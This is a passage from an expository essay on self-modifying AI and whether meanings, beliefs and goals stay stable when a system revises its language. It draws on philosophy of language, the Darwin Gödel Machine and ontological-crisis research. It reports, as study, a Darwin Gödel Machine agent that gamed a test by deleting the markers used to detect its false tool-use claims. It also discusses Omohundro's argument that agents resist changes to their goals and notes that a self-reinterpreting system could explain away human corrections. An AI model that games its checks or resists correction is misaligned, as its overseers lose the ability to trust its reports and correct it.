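Bundy and Li think that two of ABC's operations correspond to the students' moves, but ABC could not carry them out on polyhedra. Its theories are written in Datalog, a small part of first-order logic that has constants and variables but no functions. This lets ABC check every observation. With 100 constants, a two-place predicate can yield at most 10,000 facts, so a program can always finish working out which ones follow. Full first-order logic has no procedure that is certain to give an answer for every sentence. But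 a definition of a polyhedron needs functions and statements that something exists, and Datalog's rules can't express these in the way required.

ABC can change the vocabulary of its theories, but Datalog stays fixed and is too weak for the example that best illustrates why vocabularies must change. People would have to move ABC to full first-order logic, a step Bundy and Li leave for future work. Like Cyc's move away from frames, this doesn't show that the stronger language would need replacing too.

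Bundy and Li also doubt that any list of repair operations could be complete, because "human ingenuity is unbounded" and different logics allow different repairs. For example, a logic that sorts objects into types also allows changes to the types. Yet the operations in the last column of the table come from an exhaustive analysis of how two expressions can match or fail to match, so a short list may cover all the small steps for a given logic. But nobody can list in advance every worthwhile combination of those steps, or every new logic in which someone might want to work.

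### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

Recent programs can rewrite far more of their own code than Eurisko could, because large language models are good at programming. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) uses tests instead of the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required. It starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and a Python program that gives the model instructions and tools. The system selects an agent, has it modify its own Python code, and tests the new version on programming problems. It keeps an archive of agents, so a version that scores poorly can still become the ancestor of a better one.

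The best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults to fix, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves better tools for editing files and learned to compare several attempts at a solution. Versions of the system without the archive, or without self-modification, did worse.

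The system made these large gains without changing its language. The agents wrote Python throughout, the underlying language model stayed the same, and the system could not edit the procedure that chose agents from the archive. A new editing tool is a little like a new word, since the model can call it by name, but it could already be defined in Python.

The problem with H59 recurred in a side experiment, where the system was supposed to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect false reports.

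Several successors let programs change more. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its descendants' performance as well as its own score. This could matter when a program changes its vocabulary, because the change may slow the program down at first and help only after later versions have built on it. The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which creates new tools for itself while working on a problem.

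According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents makes even the procedure for modifying agents editable, and its gains extend across different types of task. This is closer to what Lenat wanted when he stored Eurisko's control procedure as ordinary concepts, and it works better than his attempt. But it still changes how a program searches for improvements without changing the meaning of the language it writes them in.

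An agent of this kind could invent a new notation, write an interpreter for it in Python and work in that notation from then on. Its first programs in the notation would probably be worse than its Python programs, because the language model has learned from an enormous amount of Python and would have seen no examples of the new notation. The agent would also have little to gain on the benchmarks, which consist of problems in existing programming languages.

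## When two languages mean the same

A program that adopts a new notation still has records in the old one, so it needs to determine which sentences in the two notations mean the same, and the symbols alone don't reliably show this. Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, imagines a Minister of Scientific Language who wants people to stop using words for thoughts and feelings and to talk about states of the body instead. Even if everyone obeys, the minister can't tell whether they have given up the old concepts or now express them with the new phrases. The reverse happened with the robot whose On came to include leaning, since its words stayed the same but the meaning of one changed.

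Anyone who says that a mind kept or revised its semantics therefore needs some test for sameness of meaning. Philosophers disagree about whether an exact test is possible.

### Carnap on choosing a language

In *The Logical Syntax of Language* (1934), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap argued that people may adopt any logic and any form of language they like, as long as they state its rules clearly. On this view, a classical logician and an intuitionist have chosen different languages, and neither has made a mistake.

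Carnap's *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950) extended this idea to questions about what exists. To talk about a new kind of thing, people adopt a linguistic framework, which is a set of new expressions with rules for using them. Within the framework of numbers, we can calculate whether there is a prime number greater than 100 (101 is one). But Carnap thought there is no factual answer to whether numbers really exist apart from any framework. He thought the only real issue is whether to adopt the framework, which can be simple or efficient but not true or false.

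Facts can still influence the choice. Every measurement gives a rational number (a fraction), so physicists could describe positions with fractions alone. But then the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1 would have no length, because √2 is not a fraction, and geometry would become very complicated. Experience also suggests using three coordinates for space, but Carnap thought it might be sensible to use four if reliable observers saw balls pass out of sealed boxes.

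According to Carnap, adopting a framework requires a general word for the new kind of thing and variables that range over things of that kind. By this standard, the blocks program can add Heavy without a new framework, because Heavy applies to the same blocks as before, but it needs a new one to replace On with OnDay, because the variable t ranges over days.

If Carnap is right that there is no one correct language, a self-modifying mind can compare languages by what they help it achieve and how much work they take. It would keep its language only while no other seemed more useful, so a language that was reflectively stable for one set of tasks might not be for another.

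### Quine on meaning and belief

The American philosopher W. V. Quine denied that there is a sharp difference between choosing a language and forming a belief. Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) accepts that truth depends on both language and the world, but rejects the idea that every truth can be divided into a part that depends on each. For example, "Brutus killed Caesar" would be false if history had gone differently, but also if "killed" meant "fathered". If truths could be divided this way, some sentences, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", would be true because of their meanings alone. Philosophers call such sentences analytic. Quine argued that attempts to explain analyticity are circular, because they rely on notions such as "has the same meaning", which we can't explain without analyticity.

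Listing some sentences of a formal language under the heading "Semantical Rules" does not help. Quine objects that we then know which sentences have the label but not what the label means. Suppose the designers of the blocks program give this label to the covering axiom but not to On(a, b). The program might refuse to delete any sentence with the label, but that is a policy about revision, and the designers could have protected other sentences.

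According to Quine, we test our beliefs against experience as a group. When a prediction fails, we have to change some belief, but the failure doesn't determine which one. If the robot finds that On(c, a) and Clear(a) are both true, it can drop the covering axiom, decide that leaning doesn't count as being "on", or conclude that its camera was wrong. Quine held that we can keep any sentence if we change enough others, and that no sentence is safe from revision. He included the law that every sentence is either true or false, which some physicists and philosophers had suggested giving up to simplify quantum mechanics.

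This would explain why it was hard to say whether a program that drops the covering axiom has changed its beliefs or the meaning of Clear. There may be no fact about which one it changed. If so, an instruction to revise beliefs but never meanings is incomplete until someone lists the sentences to protect.

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) made a more radical claim about translation. He imagined a linguist studying a language that no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist finds that the speaker agrees to "Gavagai?" whenever a rabbit is in view. But "gavagai" might apply to rabbits, to attached rabbit parts, or to brief stages in a rabbit's life. Pointing can't settle this, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of one.

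The linguist cannot rule out stages just by asking whether this is the same gavagai as the one a minute ago. A stage does not last that long, so a "yes" would count against stages if the linguist had translated "is the same as" correctly. But the linguist could instead translate that phrase as "is a stage of the same animal as", and then a "yes" is what we would expect if "gavagai" applied to stages. Quine concluded that two complete translation manuals could fit everything speakers are disposed to say and still contradict each other, and neither would be the right one.

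Reading a program's code may not settle what its words refer to. If a robot keeps one record for each rabbit and updates it from moment to moment, the word tied to that record seems to refer to a rabbit, but a follower of Quine could reply that the record stands for a series of rabbit stages. Quine considered a similar objection about bilingual people. He was willing to grant that their translations are somehow in their nerves, but said that another bilingual person could translate differently and otherwise speak both languages in the same way.

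A designer might not mind this kind of indeterminacy, since a robot will behave the same whether its word refers to rabbits or to rabbit stages. Nick Bostrom argues in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* that the indeterminacy is in one sense a matter of degree, and that the degree is probably not very high.

### Rebuilding the ship at sea

Otto Neurath, another member of the Vienna Circle, compared people who revise their language to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea without ever docking. He made the comparison in *Protocol Sentences* (Neurath, 1932), where he argued against the idea that science could start from a set of perfectly clear observation reports. Every language contains some vague words, and making one word more precise may make another vaguer. People may also have to discard observation reports as well as laws.

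Neurath imagined a machine whose gears are held in place by the laws and reports that scientists already accept. A bell rings if someone feeds in a new report that contradicts them. People must then replace the report or rebuild the machine. Bundy's ABC system works a little like this, except that it also suggests how to rebuild the machine.

Neurath also argued that Robinson Crusoe is related to his self of the day before as he is to his companion Friday. To use yesterday's notes, Crusoe has to fit them into the language he uses today, as he would with Friday's notes. A program has to do the same with its old records, as the leaning block example showed.

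Quine adopted the comparison and added that the ship stays afloat because each change leaves most of it intact. We have to use part of the old language to make any change, but not necessarily the same part each time. The comparison therefore doesn't show that any plank is permanent or that every plank will eventually need replacing, and a universal base language might be a plank that never needs replacing.

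Engineers can shut a program down and replace all its code at once. But they still have to judge the new version in some language of their own, so they can't assess it from outside all language.

### Does every new belief change every meaning?

If beliefs are tested against experience together, perhaps words also get their meanings together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) uses "meaning holism" for views on which the meanings of all the words in a language depend on each other. Suppose a word's meaning consists of all the beliefs and inferences in which it occurs. Then a new belief about Australia slightly changes what "squirrel" means, because "squirrel" is connected to "animal", "animal" to "koala", and "koala" to "Australia". NARS, whose terms get their meanings from their relations to other terms, comes close to implementing this view.

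If this is right, nothing that learns can have a fixed semantics, and even a short proof would be invalid. When the blocks program derives ¬Clear(b), it gains a belief about what is clear, so the meaning of Clear changes between the premises and the conclusion. The encyclopedia entry lists other odd consequences. Nobody could change their mind about a claim, because the sentence would mean something else once they accepted it. Two people would mean the same by their words only if they shared every belief, and then neither could tell the other anything new.

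A natural response is that only some connections are part of a word's meaning. In *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, Block gives the example of "chase", which might mean "try to catch". But this response needs a principled distinction between connections that are part of the meaning and those that aren't, which is close to the distinction Quine rejected.

Jackman (1999), in *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*, argues that a meaning can depend on all of a speaker's beliefs without changing every time one of them does. Similarly, an election result depends on every vote, but a single vote rarely changes it. Suppose On means whichever relation makes the largest number of the program's records true. If 97 of its 100 records fit "rests on top of" and only 60 fit "rests on top of or leans against", one more record can't change the meaning, though a long run of records about leaning blocks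 could. Meanings would be stable for most of the time a program was learning, but nothing would guarantee that they stayed the same for ever.

*Multiple Meanings and the Stability of Content* (Margolis and Laurence, 1998) examines another suggestion, Eric Lormand's view that each symbol has several meanings at once. A new belief could then change some of those meanings without changing the others.

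Many holists accept that meanings change all the time but say that similarity is enough. You and I may not mean exactly the same by "cat", but we share most of our beliefs about cats and so understand each other well enough. Fodor and Lepore's basic objection, in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), is that similarity of meaning presupposes sameness of meaning. If two programs share 99 of their 100 beliefs about blocks, then 99 beliefs of one have the same content as 99 beliefs of the other, and a holist isn't entitled to say that.

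A holist could compare the pattern of connections instead, without assuming that any two beliefs match. But the upside-down reading of the blocks language had the same pattern as the intended one, so this method would count "on" and "under" as perfectly similar. The method also needs a link between the words and the blocks.

Fodor and Lepore prefer to deny that any inferences are part of meaning. One of their arguments, described in the encyclopedia entry, starts from the idea that a phrase's meaning depends on the meanings of its words. We can usually infer that a pet fish weighs less than three ounces, but this doesn't follow from its being a pet or from its being a fish. They conclude that the inference can't be part of what "pet fish" means. Holists can reply that "weighs less than three ounces if it's a fish" is part of what we infer from "pet". In *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual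 Role*, Fodor and Lepore discuss the alternative, an old view that a word's meaning is its relation to things in the world.

### Reference to things outside the mind

In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that people can refer to something without having correct beliefs about it. In 1700 nobody knew that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen, but the word "water" already referred to the stuff in lakes and rivers. When chemists discovered its composition, they learned something about water without changing what the word referred to. A name such as "Aristotle" refers to a particular man because a chain of speakers connects our use of it to the people who first named him, even if much of what we believe about him is wrong.

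This helps anyone who wants a learning system with a fixed semantics. If Heavy refers to the property that a robot's scales respond to, the robot could replace its whole theory of weight without changing what Heavy refers to. Putnam himself later used his model-theoretic argument to question whether causal connections could fix reference.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes more ordinary difficulties. The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland. Europeans misunderstood it and used it for the island, which it now refers to, although the chain of speakers leads back to the mainland. A series of programs could change the reference of a word in the same way if one version misread its predecessor's records and later versions copied the mistake.

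It is also unclear what someone names by pointing at an example. A red wooden cube is a block, a toy and a piece of wood, so the speaker needs some beliefs about which kind of thing the new word names. On other theories, a word refers to whatever makes people use it now. But if a robot uses "cat" for cats and for small dogs in bad light, such a theory has to explain why the word doesn't mean "cat or small dog in bad light", in which case the robot would never be wrong.

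Words such as "unless" and "of" are even harder, because there is nothing to point at. But in a symbolic system, rules of inference can at least fix how a word like "unless" works. Causal connections might then keep the meanings of Heavy and On stable, and the rules might do the same for the logical words.

### "Mass" before and after Einstein

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists who adopt a radically new theory also change their language, often by giving new meanings to words they already use, such as "mass". In a passage from 1970 that Davidson quotes, Kuhn writes that such words come to "attach to nature" in different ways. He called the old and new theories incommensurable, meaning that scientists cannot translate both into any neutral vocabulary without loss.

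Newton's physics makes two claims about mass. A body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and its mass does not depend on its speed. In Einstein's theory of relativity, momentum p follows a different law:

p = mv / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here v is the body's speed, c is the speed of light, and m is the rest mass, which does not depend on speed. We can also define a relativistic mass, m / √(1 − v²/c²), which grows as the body speeds up. If a body with a rest mass of 1 kilogram moves at 60 per cent of the speed of light, the square root is 0.8 and the relativistic mass is 1.25 kilograms. Either quantity could translate Newton's word, but neither makes both of his claims true:

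| Newton's claim | If "mass" means rest mass | If "mass" means relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum is mass times velocity | false | true |
| Mass does not depend on speed | true | false |

The philosopher Hartry Field concluded in 1973 that Newton's word partly referred to each quantity, and that there was no fact about which one it really referred to.

Quine had discussed almost the same case. He wrote that if physicists revised mechanics so that momentum was no longer proportional to velocity, people would probably see this as a change of theory and not specifically as a change of meaning. Relativity made this revision. Kuhn and Quine therefore describe the same event differently, and it is hard to see what experiment could show which of them is right.

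A mind with Newtonian records faces a smaller practical problem than the word "incommensurable" suggests. The Earth moves round the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second, and at that speed the two masses of a 1-kilogram body differ by only about 5 micrograms. Most old records are accurate enough on either reading. For very fast particles, the mind would have to split the word "mass" in two, as GALILEO did with "energy", and work out which quantity each old claim needed. This would change the mind's language, but in a way the mind can describe and manage.

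### Davidson against untranslatable schemes

Could a mind revise its language so thoroughly that its thoughts had no translation into ours? Davidson argues that this idea makes no sense. His target is the view that people can have different conceptual schemes, or ways of organising experience, such that what is true in one can't even be stated in another. The argument has five main steps:

1. People whose languages translate into each other share a scheme. A truly different scheme would therefore belong to a language that we can't translate.
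2. To say that such a scheme exists, we need a reason to think that the alien activity is language at all, and the reason can't be that we have translated it.
3. We might say that it is a language because it organises the world, or experience. But to organise a closet is to arrange the things in it. To recognise what the aliens were arranging, we would have to pick out many of the same things as they do, and then we could translate part of what they said.
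4. We might instead say that it is a language because its sentences fit the evidence. But sentences that fit all possible evidence are simply true, so a different scheme would be one that is largely true but untranslatable.
5. We don't understand truth apart from translation. Tarski's test for a definition of truth requires it to imply sentences such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", where the second half translates the German. "True but untranslatable" therefore gives us nothing we can use to identify a different scheme.

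Davidson then considers languages we can translate only in part. Suppose a friend with good eyesight looks at a ketch and calls it a yawl, a similar sailing boat with its rear mast in a different place. You would probably decide that your friend uses the word "yawl" differently, not that they misjudged where the mast is. To interpret anyone, we have to assume that most of their beliefs are true by our standards. Where differences remain, no evidence can force us to attribute them to concepts rather than beliefs. Davidson concludes that we can't intelligibly say either that people have different conceptual schemes or that they all share one.

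Many philosophers resist the second and fifth steps. Thomas Nagel objected in 1986 that Davidson was confusing what exists with what we could recognise. He imagined people who never develop mentally beyond the age of nine. They could not translate our physics, and a philosopher among them could use the same argument to conclude that no such physics was possible. We know this conclusion would be false, and we may be in a similar position.

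Kuhn replied in 1983 that learning a language is different from translating it. Historians can learn to use "phlogiston", chemists' old name for a substance they thought burning things gave off, although modern chemistry has no term that translates it in every context. Similarly, the blocks program can't translate Heavy into On and Clear, but it can add the word to its language and learn to use it. Tarski's test also allows this, since we may extend the language in which we state the truth conditions. Davidson can accept such cases, because he agrees that one language may have predicates that another can't match. He says we can understand these predicates because the two languages are about the same objects and most of the rest translates.

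A long series of self-modifications could be a harder case for the argument. Davidson imagines that we can translate Saturnian, and that Saturnians can translate Plutonian into their language, but that we cannot translate Plutonian. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. With a series of programs, we might have good evidence, because each version could record how it translated its predecessor's files, and we could check the early records. We might understand less and less of the later records but still have reason to think that the latest program was using a language.

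This could happen only if something was lost at each step. If every new language translated completely into the one before it, we could combine the translations to translate the latest language into ours. But self-modifying programs would often add words like Heavy, which the previous language can't express.

Even if Davidson's argument succeeds, it rules out only a language that we couldn't translate at all. A mind could keep revising its language forever, as long as enough of the language remained translatable at each stage.

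### Formal tests of equivalence

When two theories have explicit axioms, logicians have exact tests for whether they are equivalent. A theory T is interpretable in a theory U if we can translate T's vocabulary into U's so that U proves the translation of everything T proves. If each is interpretable in the other, the theories are mutually interpretable. Mutual interpretability implies, for example, that if one theory is consistent, so is the other.

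Mutual interpretability is a weak test for sameness of meaning. Let U be the blocks theory with On and Clear, and let T be the same theory with the predicate Heavy added and no axioms about it. U is interpretable in T, since T contains it. To interpret T in U, we can translate Heavy(x) as x = x. Every theorem of T then becomes a theorem of U, because T's axioms don't mention Heavy. The theories are therefore mutually interpretable, but the translation turns Heavy(b), which means that the green block is heavy, into b = b, which is true whatever the block weighs.

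Definitional equivalence is a stricter test. It also requires the original theory to prove that each formula is equivalent to the result of translating it into the other language and back. Heavy(b) fails because it comes back as b = b, and T doesn't prove the two equivalent.

Here is a pair of theories that passes. Suppose one program describes a single tower with the predicate Higher. Its axioms state that no block is higher than itself, and that if x is higher than y and y is higher than z, then x is higher than z. Another program uses HigherOrSame, with axioms that make it the corresponding order in which every block is related to itself. These definitions translate between them:

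HigherOrSame(x, y) ↔ Higher(x, y) ∨ x = y

Higher(x, y) ↔ HigherOrSame(x, y) ∧ ¬(x = y)

If we translate Higher(x, y) into the second language and back, we get

(Higher(x, y) ∨ x = y) ∧ ¬(x = y)

This is equivalent to Higher(x, y), because no block is higher than itself. The translation works in the other direction too, so either program could switch to the other's language without losing anything it can express.

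If two theories have finitely many axioms, a program can confirm that a proposed translation meets the stricter test by checking a finite list of proofs, one for each translated axiom and one for each predicate translated there and back. But no program can determine, for every pair of theories, whether a suitable translation exists.

Definitional equivalence can also be too strict. It requires both theories to be about the same collection of things, so it doesn't apply directly to a geometry whose basic objects are points and one whose basic objects are lines. Logicians have a looser test, Morita equivalence, which allows a translation to construct new objects from old ones, such as a line from a pair of points. Neither test helps much with Newton's and Einstein's theories, which agree only approximately.

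These tests also don't measure how easy a language is to use. A theory with the predicate Down₄₀ is definitionally equivalent to one without it, even though the predicate can make sentences far shorter.

More seriously, formal tests don't check what the words are about. Suppose a third program uses the predicate Heavier, with axioms stating that no block is heavier than itself and that if x is heavier than y and y is heavier than z, then x is heavier than z. These axioms have the same form as the ones for Higher, so the two theories are definitionally equivalent, even though one is about height and the other about weight. If a faulty update connected the word Higher to a robot's scales instead of its camera, the robot's theory would still pass every formal test. To find the fault, someone would have to put a light block on top of a heavy one and see which the robot called higher.

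## Keeping beliefs and goals when the language changes

Suppose that before the faulty update, the robot's goal was to keep the red block higher than all the others, so it put the red block on top of the tower. Now that the word Higher responds to its scales, it might glue lead weights to the red block and leave it on the table. The goal has the same wording and the robot's plans still work, but they no longer achieve what its designers wanted.

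A mind that revises its language takes this kind of risk with every belief and goal it stated in the old terms. If the risk is high enough, the mind might have good reason to keep an inferior language.

### Ontological crises

Designers often state an agent's goal as a utility function over states in its model of the world. Such a goal may stop making sense when the agent replaces its ontology, the kinds of things its model contains. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum theory, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not mention them at all.

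Newton's term "mass" would cause a similar problem. Suppose a program's goal is to maximise the total mass in a warehouse, and it then learns relativity. If "mass" means rest mass, the program should bring in more blocks. If it means relativistic mass, which grows with speed, the program could also increase the total by moving its blocks faster.

Designers could avoid the problem by stating the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. AIXI, for example, maximises a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent may find a way to manipulate.

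De Blanc's own method translates the utility function into the new model. It applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action, the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor reading. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another table, A, gives the probability of each reading in each state. The agent's possible actions and readings never change.

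Call the old model O₀ and the new one O₁. The agent needs a map, φ, that takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states. It can then score a new state s by averaging the old scores:

new score of s = sum over old states t of φ(t | s) × old score of t

To find φ, de Blanc also introduces a map in the other direction, called φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. A good pair of maps lets each model simulate the other. If the agent translates a new state into old terms, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts directly:

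φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ

The same should hold with the models swapped, and a state and its translation should lead to similar sensor readings. A program compares each prediction with its target using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. It then adjusts the maps to make the total divergence as small as it can.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. The program found several different pairs of maps from random starting points, and the best of ten runs gave the translation below. The last column shows how the same map would translate another goal, standing in the third of the four squares.

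| New square | Old square it corresponds to | Score if the goal was the right end | Score if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent goes to the right end, as most people would expect. Old square 3 was both one from the right end and two from the left end. With the other goal, the agent would stand in the new fourth square, which is one from the right end, rather than the new third square, which is two from the left end.

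The method compares states only by how they behave, not by their names. Since the actions and sensors are the same in both models, it would detect a change that moved the word Higher from the camera to the scales, which the formal tests of equivalence would miss. But two states can lead to the same readings whatever the agent does, such as a sealed box with a diamond in it and a sealed box with a piece of glass of the same weight. The method can exchange these states freely, even if the goal was entirely about the diamond.

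De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also doesn't cover continuous models, models with time steps of different lengths, or an agent that gets new sensors or motors.

### A fixed prior and a fixed goal

In a 2011 online discussion of ontological crises, one commenter replied that some agents would never have one. If designers give an agent a prior (its starting probabilities for every possible world) and state its utility function in the same terms, the agent never abandons its ontology. When something unexpected happens, the agent either models it in the original terms or becomes more and more confused, and the utility function still applies in both cases.

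Suppose the agent's prior allows only corridors of four squares, but gives each move a 1/10 chance of slipping and leaving the agent where it was. Walking from the left end to the right end should take three moves, but it keeps taking four, so the agent has to conclude that it slipped exactly once on each walk. The probability of that is 3 × 0.1 × 0.9³, or about 0.22, for one walk, but only about one in four million for ten walks in a row. The agent is confused in the sense that it has to believe in this coincidence, but it still knows its goal and, in this simple case, still achieves it.

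A richer prior would let the agent find a better explanation, but the goal might then refer to the wrong thing. The agent that knew only classical physics could explain quantum experiments by supposing that a huge computer, built from ordinary atoms, calculates the results and sends them to the agent's sensors. This model contains atoms, so the temperature goal is well defined, but it applies to atoms in the imaginary computer. The commenter accepted that a utility function written by people might stop matching reality as they intended.

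A universal prior has room for every theory, but designers may not be able to write the goal down in its terms. *Ontology identification* considers how to change AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI limited to programs below a certain length and running time, so that it maximises diamonds instead of reward. The programs that best predict its inputs presumably represent the world somehow, but there is no general rule for translating such a program into statements about diamonds or carbon atoms. A small, readable language makes the goal easier to state, but may leave the agent confused when it needs a theory the language can't express.

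Freezing the language would not prevent all of these problems either, because a discovery about the world can undermine a goal without any change in vocabulary. If an eighteenth-century program had the goal of collecting phlogiston, it could keep its vocabulary forever and still learn, in that vocabulary, that nothing is phlogiston. Its goal would then be meaningful but impossible to achieve.

### When a better language is worth the risk

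In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to preserve that goal. For example, an agent that loves books would refuse an offer to change it so that it enjoys burning them, because it judges the offer by its present goal and can see that its future self would burn books. Omohundro allowed for exceptions, such as an agent whose goal concerns its own goals, one whose utility function would take too much memory to store in full, and one that other agents would treat better if its goals were different.

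This is an argument for keeping what the goal refers to, which the agent may be able to do in different words. The agent has reason to freeze its language only if the gain from a better one is too small to justify the risk of a bad translation.

Suppose 60 of the robot's 100 towers stay up, and a new vocabulary would raise this to 90. Let q be the probability that the revision garbles the goal, and suppose a garbled goal produces no towers. The robot should revise if (1 − q) × 90 is more than 60, which means q must be below one in three. A later revision that would raise the number from 90 to 91 is worthwhile only if q is below 1/91, or about 1.1 per cent. If a robot with a garbled goal would also do damage as bad as the loss of 1,000 towers, this limit falls below 0.1 per cent.

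A mind that can almost fully achieve its goal, like keeping 100 towers up, therefore does better to freeze its language fairly early. If the goal has no upper limit, the mind can raise its expected score by revising the language for ever. Suppose each revision makes the mind 2 per cent better at achieving its goal but has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the goal. Each revision raises the expected score, because 1.02 × 0.99 is about 1.01. After 1,000 revisions the expected score is more than 10,000 times the original, but the probability that the goal has survived is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. An agent that maximises expected utility would still make the revisions, though its designers probably wouldn't want it to.

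The mind can often avoid the choice by adding a new language and keeping the old one. The robot could plan with Heavy and a hundred other new predicates, and still check the result with the old words and the old camera code. It would have to maintain both languages and notice if an old word stopped fitting the world, as "mass" did. Until then, adding new words for planning would not force it to change the goal.

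### Learning what the goal means

So far the goal has been a formula that the mind must protect. Abram Demski, who worked on *Understanding Trust*, proposes that the mind instead treat its designers' statements as evidence of what they want, so that it can keep working out what the goal means. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski starts from the view that nobody can write down a perfect loss function, the formula that measures how badly a learning system is doing. It follows that no feedback from people is perfect either.

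Suppose the robot's designers press a button when they like a tower. At the lowest level, the robot learns which towers they like. At the next level, it learns how to interpret the button, since one designer may press it out of habit whenever a tower is tall. Above that, it learns how to judge interpretations, and so on. Demski does not want any level to be fixed, so the robot must be able to reinterpret old feedback.

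People can't give feedback on infinitely many levels, so Demski wants the system to share what it learns between them. A preference for simple explanations, for example, could then help at every level. Without this sharing, the higher levels would stay very uncertain, which would make learning at the lower levels almost impossible. People should also be able to say how sure they are of their feedback, and to comment on both an answer and how the system reached it.

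This would help when the language changes. When the robot found that "high" could mean far from the floor or near the top of the tower, it could look at what the designers had said and done, and ask them about cases where the two meanings differ, instead of having to pick a translation and defend it.

But the proposal mostly moves the problem elsewhere. A robot that can reinterpret everything can also explain away a correction, for instance by deciding that the designer pressed the button by accident. Demski wants the system to reinterpret freely, but also wants people to be able to correct it whatever it currently believes, and these aims are in tension. Demski's first detailed design did not fully meet the requirement for reinterpretation. The learning program also has to start with some assumptions about how people's behaviour relates to what they mean, and if these are bad enough, no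 amount of feedback will correct them.

### Beliefs and new possibilities

A mind can also lose beliefs when its language changes, even if it only adds words. Suppose a robot recognises two kinds of weather, and gives rain a probability of 0.4 and dry weather 0.6. Then it learns about snow. Bayesian updating, the usual rule for changing probabilities, can't give snow a probability, because it only moves probability between possibilities that the robot can already describe.

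In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases, which they called "reverse Bayesianism". The old possibilities give up some probability to the new one but keep their ratios to each other. If snow gets 0.1, the other two share the remaining 0.9:

rain: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

dry: 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54

Rain is still two-thirds as likely as dry weather. The name fits because ordinary updating would reverse the change. If the robot later learns that it won't snow, it divides both probabilities by 0.9 and gets back to 0.4 and 0.6. Karni and Vierø derived the rule from assumptions about choice, roughly that discovering that snow is possible should not change which bets on the old possibilities an agent prefers. The rule does not determine what probability snow should get.

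The philosopher Anna Mahtani showed in 2021 that the rule can't apply to every old sentence. In one of her examples, you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob shares with his landlord. You hear someone singing in the shower and think it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. As far as you know, Bob is the only tenant, so you also give "the singer is a tenant" a probability of 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant.

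If all the old ratios stay the same, "Bob" and "a tenant" are each still as likely as "the landlord". "Bob" and "a tenant" must then have the same probability, which leaves the other tenant with a probability of zero. In another of Mahtani's examples, you think the tails side of a coin always shows a lion, then learn that some coins show Stonehenge instead. The probability of "tails" should stay at 0.5 and that of "lion" should fall, although you had treated the two as equivalent.

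Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson discuss a weaker rule that these cases don't refute. Under this rule, the old probabilities stay the same only on the assumption that one of the old possibilities is true. If nobody else lives in the flat, the probability that the singer is a tenant is still 0.5, and if the coin is the familiar kind, the probability of a lion is still 0.5. But they argue that even this rule sometimes fails, because a new possibility can change what the old evidence supports.

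In their best-known example, your partner claims to be working late, but you see your partner go into your best friend's house. You suspect an affair. Then someone suggests that the two of them may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. To use invented numbers, suppose you initially gave an affair a 10 per cent chance, and a secret visit had a probability of 0.5 if they were having one and 0.01 if they were just friends. After you see the visit, the probability of an affair is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.009), or about 85 per cent. If the thought of a party raises the probability of a secret visit between friends to 0.11, the probability of an affair falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.099), or about 34 per cent. The ratio between "affair" and "just friends" has changed, even though you had already considered both possibilities and have learned nothing new about your partner.

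A mind that adds to its language should therefore keep its original evidence as well as the probabilities it calculated from that evidence. If the blocks robot has concluded that its towers probably fall because the table shakes, and then adds the idea of weight, it can work out how much to change that conclusion only if it has stored details such as which blocks were in each tower and which towers fell.

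The robot could also reserve some probability for "something else" from the beginning, and take snow's share from that. Snow would then be a special case of a possibility the robot had already allowed for. However, "something else" makes no definite predictions, so it is hard to calculate how much an observation should raise or lower its probability.

### Natural latents

Goals and beliefs would be safer if some concepts were certain to appear in any good successor's language. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which one mind can be sure that a concept will appear in another mind's language, without knowing anything else about how that mind thinks.

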